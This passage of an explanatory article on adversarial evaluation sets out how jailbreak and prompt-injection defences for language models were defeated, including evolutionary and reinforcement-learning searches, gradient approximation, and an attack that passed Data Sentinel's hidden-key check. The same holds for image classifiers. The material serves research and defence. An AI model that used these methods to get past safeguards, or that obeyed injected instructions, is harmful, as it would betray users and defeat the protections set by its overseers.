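# Comparing adversarial attacks and defences versus assessing a model's risk from unknown future attacks

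## Two questions an adversarial evaluation can answer

An adversarial evaluation tests a machine-learning model by deliberately trying to make it fail. The tester has at least one attack, meaning a procedure for producing inputs that cause failures, and often several defences, meaning changes to the model or its surrounding software that should stop attacks from working. The tester can then compare these known attacks or defences to see which does best. Someone deploying the model will usually care more about a second question, which is how badly the model could fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Estimating this is called risk assessment. The two questions are easy to confuse because they draw on the same experiments and often the same numbers.

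### Attacks, defences and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has modified so that a model gets it wrong. The best-studied target is the image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "stop sign" to a picture. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes 2004 attacks of this kind on spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such modifications for neural networks, and the change to an image can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers later used physical objects, fooling a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers and face-recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames.

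Adversarial attacks on language models include jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will follow them.

Defenders have tried training the model on correctly labelled adversarial examples (adversarial training), screening for suspicious inputs with a second model, and cleaning up inputs before classifying them. For language models, they have also tried adding instructions about which text to trust.

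No model withstands an attacker who may do anything. Such an attacker could overwrite the model's parameters, or swap the picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one there may be no experiment that could contradict the defender's claim. Image research usually limits how much the attacker may change the input; for instance, no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. The two standard settings for the attacker's knowledge are white-box, where the attacker has the complete model and its parameters, and black-box, where the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read outputs. In either setting, the paper advises assuming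 that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883 and which cryptographers still follow in designing systems that stay secure when only the key is secret.

The threat model also limits which attacks count against a defence. If a defender claims robustness to changes of up to 1.5 by one measure of distance, an attack that exceeds this limit does not disprove the claim, even if its changes are small by another measure. The attack may still show that the claimed robustness has little practical value.

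### Adversarial risk, and the score that one attack gives

Two scores are common in this literature. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under attack. Attack success rate (ASR), the usual score for language models, is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful. Both scores depend on the attack used. To see how well either reflects the model's real vulnerability, it helps to define that vulnerability as a quantity.

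Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call it the adversarial risk. Take a model m, an input x with its correct label y, and a loss ℓ that is large when the model is wrong. Let N(x) be the set of all inputs that the threat model lets the attacker put in place of x. Then

L(m) = E [ sup { ℓ(m(x′), y) : x′ ∈ N(x) } ]

The supremum (sup) is the worst loss anywhere in N(x), and the expectation (E) averages this worst loss over inputs drawn from the data. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, L is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change produces a mistake.

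In practice L is almost always out of reach, since N(x) for an ordinary photograph contains far more images than any computer could check. What an experimenter can do is pick an attack f, which takes x and returns one point of N(x), and measure the average loss there:

L̂(m, f) = E [ ℓ(m(f(x)), y) ]

This is the surrogate risk. With the 0-or-1 loss, the robust accuracy in a published table is 1 − L̂.

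The surrogate risk cannot exceed the adversarial risk. Since f(x) is in N(x), the loss at f(x) is at most the supremum of the loss over N(x). This holds for every input, so it also holds on average, and L̂(m, f) ≤ L(m) for any attack f. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the two risks the model's obscurity to that attack. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that f fails to find.

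Because of the inequality, an attack's success is much stronger evidence than its failure. A successful attack produces an input x′, and anyone can verify the result by running the model on it. When an attack fails, N(x) may contain no harmful input, or f may have missed it. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would have found adversarial inputs if the model had any. One can often reason about this in advance. For example, if a defence includes a step with no usable gradient (the slope most attacks use to decide which way to change each pixel), an attack that climbs gradients will probably fail whether or not the model is robust.

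Ordinary test error, by contrast, is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on the whole population when it is measured on fresh inputs, and a bigger sample tends to bring it closer to that rate. The surrogate risk L̂ is biased downwards as an estimate of L. A bigger test set makes the figure for L̂ more precise but doesn't change the gap between L̂ and L, so a weak attack still underestimates L even when it is run on a hundred thousand images.

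But random testing can miss rare failures too. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. A deliberate search may find one quickly, which is a large part of the case for attacking models at all.

A new attack can undermine an old score by searching the same N(x) better, which is the case the inequality covers, or by making a kind of change that N(x) never included. L does not cover the second case, so a model could have an adversarial risk of zero for small pixel changes and still fail on a rotated picture. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-change threat models are highly limited and match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails even against small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

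The definition has a different problem for language models. If the attacker may type any text, the worst-case result is almost certain in advance. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that, for any behaviour a model has some probability of showing, there are prompts that trigger it. It is then more useful to ask how much effort it takes to find such a prompt. For this reason they defend testing before release, which can block many routes of attack and make a successful attack too difficult for some attackers.

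### A later attack and an earlier ranking

Suppose models A and B both label all 100 images in a test set correctly without an attack. A known attack, f, causes A to mislabel 30 images and B to mislabel 10, so robust accuracy against f is 70% for A and 90% for B. A researcher later publishes a second attack, g, which fits the same threat model and causes A to mislabel 35 images and B to mislabel 90.

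| Statement made before g | Status after g |
|---|---|
| f defeats A on 30 of these images and B on 10. | Still true. |
| On these images, B holds up better than A against f. | Still true. |
| A has adversarial examples for at least 30 images, and B for at least 10. | Still true, though the best lower bounds are now at least 35 and 90. |
| B withstands any allowed attack on 90 of the images. | False. The number is at most 10. |
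| B is more robust than A. | It never followed from the scores, and it now looks very unlikely. |

The last row does not strictly show that A is stronger than B either. After g, the number of images on which A is vulnerable lies between 35 and 100, and for B it lies between 90 and 100. These ranges overlap, so a third attack might defeat A on 97 images. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) gives a simpler rule, that the defence which does better against the stronger attack is the stronger defence. This seems right as a working judgement, and anyone who had to choose today should choose A. But two lower bounds cannot settle which defence is stronger. That would take an upper bound for A below 90. Suppose somebody produced a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change could alter A's answer, for 40 of the images. A could then fail on at most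 60, so it would stay ahead of B against every future attack within that threat model.

The tester can also improve on reporting f and g separately by scoring each input by the worst attack on it, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. An image then counts as lost if either attack succeeds. The total lost is between 35 and 65 for A, depending on how many images are lost to both attacks, and between 90 and 100 for B. This scoring also avoids reporting that A beats B against one attack while B beats A against another, which they consider useless, especially if one of the attacks is weak.

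The conclusion that B did better than A against f held up because f had the same chance at both models and the same person counted the results. Published success rates are often measured under less equal conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which a jailbreaking method called Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and an older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, scored 0.31. For each harmful request, the newer method drew 392 responses (8 from each of 49 sampling settings) and submitted the most promising one for scoring, while the older method drew only one. A request that succeeds one time in a hundred will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98, so the extra tries could account for much of the difference.

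Their own experiment supports this point. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 samples per request at a high-randomness setting, the success rate was 0.83. The study that published those requests reported 0.31 for a single try. A ranking by ASR therefore requires the same threat model, the same kind of requests and the same rule for turning many attempts into one success. Readers who can't find out how successes were counted have little reason to trust the ranking.

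### Three uses of the word "oracle"

An evaluation also needs a way to judge whether an attack succeeded. This is usually easy for images, because the test set comes with correct labels. It can be hard for a chatbot's answer to a harmful request, and one of the three senses of "oracle" in this subject comes from that difficulty.

In this sense the oracle is an ideal judge. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) defines an oracle as the noise-free decision process that generates the true labels for a task, which for images often means a group of human annotators. Chouldechova and colleagues use the word similarly, for the criterion that would say correctly whether a response is harmful. Testers do not have that criterion to hand. They have a working judge, often another language model, and it makes mistakes. If α is the true success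 rate, the rate that the tester should expect to see is

(true-positive rate) × α + (false-positive rate) × (1 − α)

In one of their examples, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on one system, against 76% and 16% on the other, the expected scores are 60% and 46%. The tester would then report a difference in safety that does not exist. Judge errors also mean that a reported success proves an attack works only if someone has read the output correctly. For this reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked their successful attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

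Security researchers use "oracle" differently, to mean a device that answers queries. Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, use "oracle access only" to describe an attacker who can submit inputs to the model and see its outputs but knows little else about it.

The remaining sense of "oracle" is nearly the opposite, a party who knows everything relevant. In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) connect the two senses by modelling each piece of an attacker's knowledge as an "information extraction oracle". One oracle returns only the predicted label for a query, another the model's scores, and another all its parameters. They then order these oracles by how much each one reveals, so that a threat model can specify exactly what the attacker has.

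An oracle-style evaluation is a type of full-knowledge evaluation, in which the evaluator knows both the attack and the defence and compares outputs across them, as in the example of A and B. An evaluator who knows f completely may still know nothing about g. The term "oracle-style" is descriptive and has no settled use in the literature.

### Who holds the knowledge

An evaluator's knowledge changes the result of the contest only when the evaluator shares it with the attacker or the defender, and the direction of the change depends on which of them receives it.

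An evaluation tests a defence harder when the attacker knows about the defence. Uesato and colleagues examined a detector that flags images to which a statistical model of natural pictures assigns low probability. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of normal images, the detector caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about it. When the attacker instead searched for misclassified images to which the model assigned high probability, the detector caught 0% at the same threshold.

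The effect is not always so large. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence against prompt injection that runs an AI agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. Their search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge of its design and code. Persistent search therefore accounted for most of the attack's success, and knowledge of the defence added 19 percentage points.

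A test is easier to pass when the defender knows the attack in advance. Carlini illustrates this with a toy cipher. Rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, and the attack rotates each letter back by 13. A defender who knows that attack can rotate by 14 instead, which defeats it every time but makes the cipher no more secure. Machine-learning defenders can do the same unintentionally. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model trained on the output of one attack may become robust to that attack alone, for instance by making gradients useless, so testing it with the same attack is likely to overstate its robustness. They add that this holds even if the attack was the strongest available when training began, because it is probably no longer the strongest against a model trained to resist it.

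An attacker who knows m can choose f to suit it, which raises L̂(m, f) towards L(m). A defender who knows f can choose m to make L̂(m, f) small, but this need not reduce L(m). Only the attacker's knowledge therefore brings the measurement closer to L(m), which a risk assessment aims to estimate. The score of a defence designed with knowledge of the attack can still be a useful reference point for a defence designed without it.

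### How the literature draws the distinction

Few authors speak of comparison and risk assessment in so many words. They have several pairs of terms that cut near the same place.

The most common distinction is between static and adaptive attacks. Testers fix a static attack in advance and reuse it unchanged against every defence, whereas an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) applies both to AI agents. Its static attacks are fixed templates, and its adaptive attacks are revised according to their results against the defence. For the defences with the best static scores, attack success rates were low on the templates but reached up to 50% under adaptive attack. Static attacks suit comparisons because every defence faces the same test. Adaptive attacks give a better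 idea of the worst case, but they make defences harder to rank because each one faces a different attack. Nasr and colleagues also followed each defence's original test procedure, and they state that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish existing attacks from unforeseen ones, and hold that a defence's effectiveness depends on both. An unforeseen attack is one that the designer did not know of or use when building the defence. Whether an attack is unforeseen is separate from whether it is static or adaptive. A fixed list of prompts can be unforeseen if the designer never saw it, and an adaptive attack can consist entirely of familiar techniques with the settings changed. Strong adaptive testing is the best substitute for future attackers that most researchers have, but it samples only attacks that today's testers can think of.

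Robustness claims can also be divided into empirical ones, which rest on attacks that failed, and certified ones, which rest on a proof covering every attack in a stated set. Vassilev and colleagues say that many defences have only empirical evidence, and call this a persistent challenge. They also note that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment, and the result may change when someone develops a new attack.

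Researchers sometimes also call a defence attack-specific or attack-agnostic. The closest distinction in Carlini and colleagues is between defences built for one threat model and those meant to improve robustness in general. For general claims about images, they recommend testing with rotations, common corruptions such as blur, and random noise, and they insist that the defender must not train on these tests. This is the distinction that concerns changes outside N(x), which a search inside N(x) cannot find, however thorough it is.

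In his 2018 recommendations, Carlini argues that a defence is interesting for security only if it withstands future attacks, so the designers of a new defence have to show that it works against those too. Stopping existing attacks is necessary, but by his count well over half of the defences proposed in more than 200 papers could already do that. Nobody can test a defence against an attack that does not exist yet, so in practice he asks researchers to finish specifying the defence, then work out what could defeat it and try it. He also objects to comparing a new defence's 90% against fixed attacks with an old defence's 10% against adaptive ones, which he called the most common comparison in the literature. He likens this to ranking two classifiers by their scores on different datasets.

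He has since marked that page as out of date and sends readers to the 2019 paper, which makes the same argument more formally. The paper calls robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and the only way to test this experimentally is to try hard to break the defence and fail. Nasr and colleagues describe the same limit for language models, where an empirical evaluation can at most fail to prove that the defence is broken.

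Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for running adversarial evaluations. The first is security, where a real adversary stands to gain from the model's mistakes. The second is worst-case reliability, because a system that a determined attacker cannot make misbehave is unlikely to misbehave by chance. The third is scientific, to measure how far machine perception still is from human perception, since tiny changes that people ignore can reduce an otherwise excellent classifier to guesswork. Carlini and colleagues hold that all three purposes require some sense of the defence's maximum vulnerability, so even a researcher who only wants to track progress needs a strong attack, not just a ranking against known ones.

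## Defences tested again with stronger attacks, in 2018 and 2025

In 2018 two research groups tested recent defences for image classifiers with stronger attacks than the designers had used, and found that most gave little or no protection. A third group did the same with twelve language-model defences in 2025 and got a similar result. The designers' measurements were mostly sound, and the later groups could often reproduce them, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about attacks the designers had not run. Some defences also changed rank when the attack changed, so these cases are relevant to comparing defences as well as to assessing risk.

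### Obscurity and gradient masking

Uesato and colleagues, one of the 2018 groups, suspected that many defences had high obscurity, the gap L(m) − L̂(m, f) between adversarial and surrogate risk. Nobody can compute this gap directly, but a stronger attack gives a minimum for it. If attack f causes mistakes on 25% of images and a new attack causes mistakes on 90%, the model's obscurity to f is at least 65 percentage points. They call a model "transparent" if it has low obscurity to some attack that takes little compute. A transparent model can still be weak. An undefended classifier, for example, is usually transparent because a standard attack finds nearly all of its failures, which lets its owner discover the weakness before deployment.

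The standard attack on an image classifier is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the image slightly along the gradient of the loss, brings any pixel that has changed more than the threat model allows back within the limit, and repeats, sometimes thousands of times.

Gradient masking occurs when a model has no useful gradient for this search to follow, even though harmful images exist within the allowed distance. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values before classifying an image, a minute change to one pixel usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to choose a direction. Somewhat larger changes survive the rounding and can still fool the classifier. Random processing steps and very long chains of computation can also spoil the gradient, and designers may add them without intending to mask it.

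Uesato and colleagues got round masked gradients with a search that never asks for one. Their method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), dates from 1992. It draws a random pattern v that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel value, then runs the complete defended model twice, on x + δv and on x − δv, where δ is a small fixed amount. If J is the margin by which the correct label leads the others, then

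[ J(x + δv) − J(x − δv) ] / 2δ × v

is a rough estimate of the direction in which that margin grows. The attack averages this over many random patterns, steps the opposite way, pulls the image back inside the limit, and repeats. It needs only the model's outputs. And because δ has a definite size, the search can notice a drop that lies just beyond a flat patch. It is orders of magnitude less efficient than following a gradient, so it makes sense mainly where the gradient is missing or suspect.

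### Five image defences and a reversed ranking

For each defence, Uesato and colleagues first repeated the original kind of test under standard conditions. They then ran an attack chosen to get past whatever had obstructed the original attack. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

| Defence | Test images, and largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
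|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | Below 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | Just under 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | Below 1% |
| High-level Guided Denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% |

Only PixelDefend and JPEG compression needed the gradient-free search. The High-level Guided Denoiser is a neural network that cleans up an image before it reaches the classifier. Its designers had used a transfer attack, computing adversarial images for the bare classifier and then feeding them to the defended one. Such an attack can fail simply because the two systems differ. Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, which reduced accuracy to zero. For the randomised defence, they averaged the gradient over many random resizings so that the attack could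 not overfit to a few of them.

These two defences had come first and second in a public competition, where the denoiser faced more than 100 attacks whose makers did not know which defence they were up against. That ranking remains a fact about those attacks. It gave no warning that both methods would collapse against an attacker who had the model. (The second-placed entry also included a form of adversarial training, which the re-test left out in order to isolate the effect of randomising.)

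PixelDefend uses a statistical model of natural pictures to change each incoming image slightly, making it more probable under that model, before classifying it. This process takes so many steps that gradients vanish on the way back through them, and PixelDefend's designers had dismissed an attack on the complete system as impractical. PixelDefend led adversarial training by 28 points in the original kind of test but trailed it by more than 35 after the gradient-free search.

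The definition of obscurity shows how this can happen. For two models A and B under the same attack f,

L(A) − L(B) = [ L̂(A, f) − L̂(B, f) ] + [ Obscurity(A, f) − Obscurity(B, f) ]

An experiment measures the first bracket, which is the difference between the two models' accuracy under attack. The model that scores higher is truly more robust only if the second bracket, the difference between their obscurities, doesn't outweigh its lead. Using the same attack on both models doesn't make their obscurities equal. PixelDefend's obscurity to its original test was more than 65 points, more than enough to overturn a 28-point lead.

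This case is an imperfect example of a failed ranking for two reasons. First, the two original scores weren't directly comparable, because PixelDefend was tested with a transfer attack and adversarial training with PGD. Running PGD on both would probably not have helped, because the vanishing gradients would still have made PixelDefend look stronger than it was. Second, the 75% comes from a replication that used a modified version of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that PixelDefend's designers had claimed 46% at the same pixel limit with an ordinary classifier. By that figure, the two defences originally scored about the same.

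The adversarially trained model withstood the same test. Uesato and colleagues had not expected it to hide its gradients, but they checked because training can produce masking that nobody intended. SPSA alone left the model with 51% accuracy, making it a slightly weaker attack than PGD here, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. They rightly called this "far from conclusive", since two searches can miss the same failures. Adversarial training has nonetheless held up well. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a paper on attacks against deployed image-reading models, still describes it as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and gives protection that does not carry over to other threat models.

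### Seven of nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking caused by the defence's design, which the team named obfuscated gradients. The team defeated six of the seven completely, and its attack on the seventh, Defense-GAN, succeeded 45% of the time.

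Their main technique was to approximate the missing gradient. The attack runs the defence normally to get its output, but when computing the gradient it replaces the step that blocks it with a smooth function that does roughly the same job. If the step is supposed to return nearly the same image with the noise removed, the gradient can be computed as if the step left the image unchanged. This reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. Two groups using quite different searches therefore got results within about a percentage point of each other, which makes it unlikely that either result was due to a quirk of implementation.

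They also found a clearer reversal than PixelDefend's in thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones and so prevents ordinary gradient descent. Its designers wrote a special attack for these strings, trained the model on that attack's output, and measured 80% accuracy against it. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80%, then cut it to 30% with their own attack at the same pixel limit. A model with adversarial training but no encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model worse. They explain that the model had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack. Although the designers had made a real attempt at an adaptive attack, its results misled them about which of the two models was better.

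There was a warning in the designers' own results. Adversarial images made for a different model reduced the encoded model's accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access left it at 80%. More access cannot make an attacker weaker, so the full-access attack must have been missing failures that were there. Athalye and colleagues list other symptoms of the same trouble:

- A single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
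- Random guessing finds adversarial images where a gradient attack finds none.
- Success does not rise when the attacker may make bigger changes.
- An attacker with no limit on changes still falls short of 100%.

Any one of these signs shows that the evaluation is too weak, and researchers can check for them without inventing a better attack. An evaluation with none of these signs may still be too weak.

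The two defences without obfuscated gradients were adversarial training and a variant called cascade adversarial training. The variant's designers had tested it with a strong attack and reported about 16% accuracy at half the usual pixel limit. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below that figure. A reader comparing published scores would still have ranked it far below thermometer encoding, which had reported 80%, even though the variant's designers had tested it properly.

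Designers responded to this criticism by testing more of their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences that covered a range of ideas and got past every one, using only techniques already in the literature. A common fault in the original tests was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without working out how the new one differed. Another was to have the search maximise a quantity that did not track the attack's success, so even a perfect search could have failed.

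Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. If each defence needs its own attack, each score depends partly on the skill and patience of whoever designed that attack, which makes defences hard to rank. The problem continued after they gave their advice. In *yet another broken defense* (2024), Carlini describes a defence accepted at a top conference that he could break by changing one line of code. The designers supplied two fixes, each of which could also be broken with a one-line change.

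### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluation got worse when researchers turned from images to language models. Researchers tested many new defences only against fixed lists of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, and others only against a generic search that used little computing power and ignored how the defence worked. To show how much this matters, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences using the same basic loop: propose candidate prompts, score them on the defended system, keep the promising ones, and use those to write the next batch.

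They ran the loop in four ways. The first used gradients, which are unreliable for text because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. The second used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model made five attempts per session and updated its parameters according to the scores. The third was an evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another graded the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, they used only the methods they thought most likely to work.

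Prompting defences add wording meant to keep the model on task. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. AgentDojo's fixed attack template had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. A third prompting defence, RPO, uses an automatically optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time.

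Other defences train the model on examples of attacks. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against MetaSecAlign was 2%, but the search raised it to 96%. Attacks found by reinforcement learning got past Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, on 100% of requests, and StruQ failed in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues compare this with adversarial training for images, which did not generalise from a stored collection of attacks and worked only when the training loop kept searching for new attacks against the current model.

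Filters put a separate detector around the model. The search succeeded about 90% of the time or more against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The remaining two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on a secret check. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of tampering. Its designers reported that it missed almost no attacks. An attack using reinforcement learning found text that passed the check and switched the model to the attacker's task, which the model then did with over 80% accuracy. The twelfth defence, MELON, runs an agent twice.

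These contrasts depend a good deal on the underlying model. The 1% figure comes from Spotlighting applied to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against injections. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same fixed template succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% with no defence, so Spotlighting did very little there even against the weak attack. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini held up better. The fixed template never worked on it, and the search succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 69% with Prompt Sandwiching, against 75% with no defence. Nasr and colleagues say that prompting defences add no robustness over the undefended model, which is hard to reconcile with the fall from 75% to 47%. They expect, perhaps correctly, that a bigger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

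Human participants and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two scored below the search. Even so, the search figures clearly underestimate how often the defences can be broken, because the search missed a working attack on nearly a third of these scenarios.

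### What a tailored attack does to a ranking

Nasr and colleagues warned against comparing their figures across defences. They followed the original tests, which counted different things as success: harmful text in one case, an unauthorised email in another, and a particular phrase or a switched task in others. The attack methods and the feedback available to the attacker also differed. RPO's 98% is for jailbreaks using reinforcement learning, while PIGuard's 71% is for prompt injections using evolutionary search, so the two figures do not show that PIGuard is the better defence.

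A shared benchmark would remove some of these inconveniences, but tailoring attacks to each defence creates a harder problem. If defences A and B each face an attack designed for them, we get a better estimate of each one's risk, but the difference between the estimates also depends on how well each attack was designed. One fixed attack shows exactly how the defences compare against that attack, but not whether one hides its weaknesses better than the other. Tailored attacks seem better for judging true robustness if the attackers put equal skill and effort into each defence, but skill is hard to equalise or even to report.

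A partial solution is to fix the attacker's procedure and budget while letting its prompts adapt. Nasr and colleagues came close to this in their AgentDojo tests, where one search algorithm attacked eight set-ups on the same 80 scenarios. These are the success rates on two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so lower is better for the defence:

| Defence | Gemini, fixed template | Gemini, search | Llama, fixed template | Llama, search |
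|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 25% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 31% | 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 35% | 99% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 33% | 82% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 1% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 23% | 95% |

On Gemini, the fixed template and the search ranked the defences in much the same order. PIGuard and MELON did best under both, and the undefended model did worst. But the template badly understated the risk, with a 0% success rate against defences that the search beat 71% and 89% of the time. On Llama, the order was less stable. Under the template, attacks succeeded 25% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching and 33% against Model Armor, but under the search the rates were 100% and 82%. On GPT-5 Mini, the template's success rate was 0% in every case, so it could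 not rank the defences, while the search's rates ranged from 47% to 81%.

Small differences in the table mean little with 80 scenarios and one search run each, and the Protect AI rows leave out some scenarios in which the attack could not have succeeded. PIGuard led, but the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% undefended. An agent that does less also gives an attacker fewer opportunities.

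MELON's rank on Llama depends on what the testers chose to tell the attacker. Its 95%, which puts it fourth, matches the result for the fully informed attacker. The uninformed attacker's 76% would have put it second, ahead of Model Armor. The 95% is the better estimate of MELON's risk, but whether MELON belongs in fourth place depends on how much a similarly well-informed attacker would gain against the other defences. Image researchers have tried to avoid such choices with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that everyone runs unchanged.

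### Objections about computing power and access

These re-tests can be criticised for giving the attacker unlimited computing power, which no real attacker has. Athalye and colleagues reply that an artificial cap makes the result meaningless, and that a model that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues say they set out to learn whether a defence works, which they treat as a separate question from how hard it is to break. They accept that some security legitimately rests on the amount of computation an attack needs, as in cryptography, but only when that amount is beyond current technology, which rules out a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours.

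*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) takes the other side. Real attackers have limited resources and choose attacks that are worth the effort, so a defender may achieve as much by making attacks take more effort as by making them fail. Classical security calls the effort needed to break a system the work factor. The paper counts the arithmetic operations that an attack uses, including those of any helper model, and plots the share of harmful requests that succeed against the average computation used. This puts very different attacks on the same axis. It also distinguishes between two models that both end at 100% if one complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth.

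They tried three standard attacks on ten models, allowing up to ten queries per request. A gradient attack needed about 20 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and 400 trillion on the 7-billion-parameter version. Most of that twentyfold increase comes from running a model 14 times as large, since each step of the attack runs the target model over a hundred times. An attack that wraps requests in ready-made templates uses little compute, and it needed less than three times as much for the larger model as for the smaller one.

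Even with costs measured on the same scale, which model did better depended on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The gradient attack succeeded more often against the safety-trained version (67%) than against the original (36%). When a second language model rewrote the prompts instead, the attack succeeded less often against the safety-trained version (75%) than against the original (98%). Like the success rates, the measured costs apply only to the three attacks tested. A better attack may cost less, so each figure is at best an upper limit on what an attacker needs to spend.

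Successful attacks in the 2025 study often took few queries, so they did not require unlimited resources. Where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The highest median for any pairing of model and defence was 110. These medians exclude scenarios where the search never succeeded.

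The contest gives some support to the view that the effort an attack requires matters. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON did not stop every attack, but it would be a serious obstacle to an attacker who can send only a few emails before someone notices. However, success per submission is a noisy measure when participants differ in skill and effort. On another task, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, though the filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers.

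Another objection is that the search against the filters used each detector's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see. Nasr and colleagues reply with Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a defence should work even when the attacker knows its design. They also cite a contest whose participants had less access. Participants did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, but they still beat every challenge. However, they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which someone who plants instructions in a stranger's inbox usually cannot do. The objection therefore still partly applies to prompt injection.

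*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) explains that an attacker who sees only ordinary answers may be unable to tell whether a planted instruction had any effect, and so has little to learn from. The paper's defence stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks. A separate language model then attacked it on 30 scenarios, with information ranging from full knowledge to outputs alone. Reporting results for each level of access seems better than arguing over which level is realistic, since readers can pick the one that fits the deployment.

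### Whether the problem is well enough defined to measure

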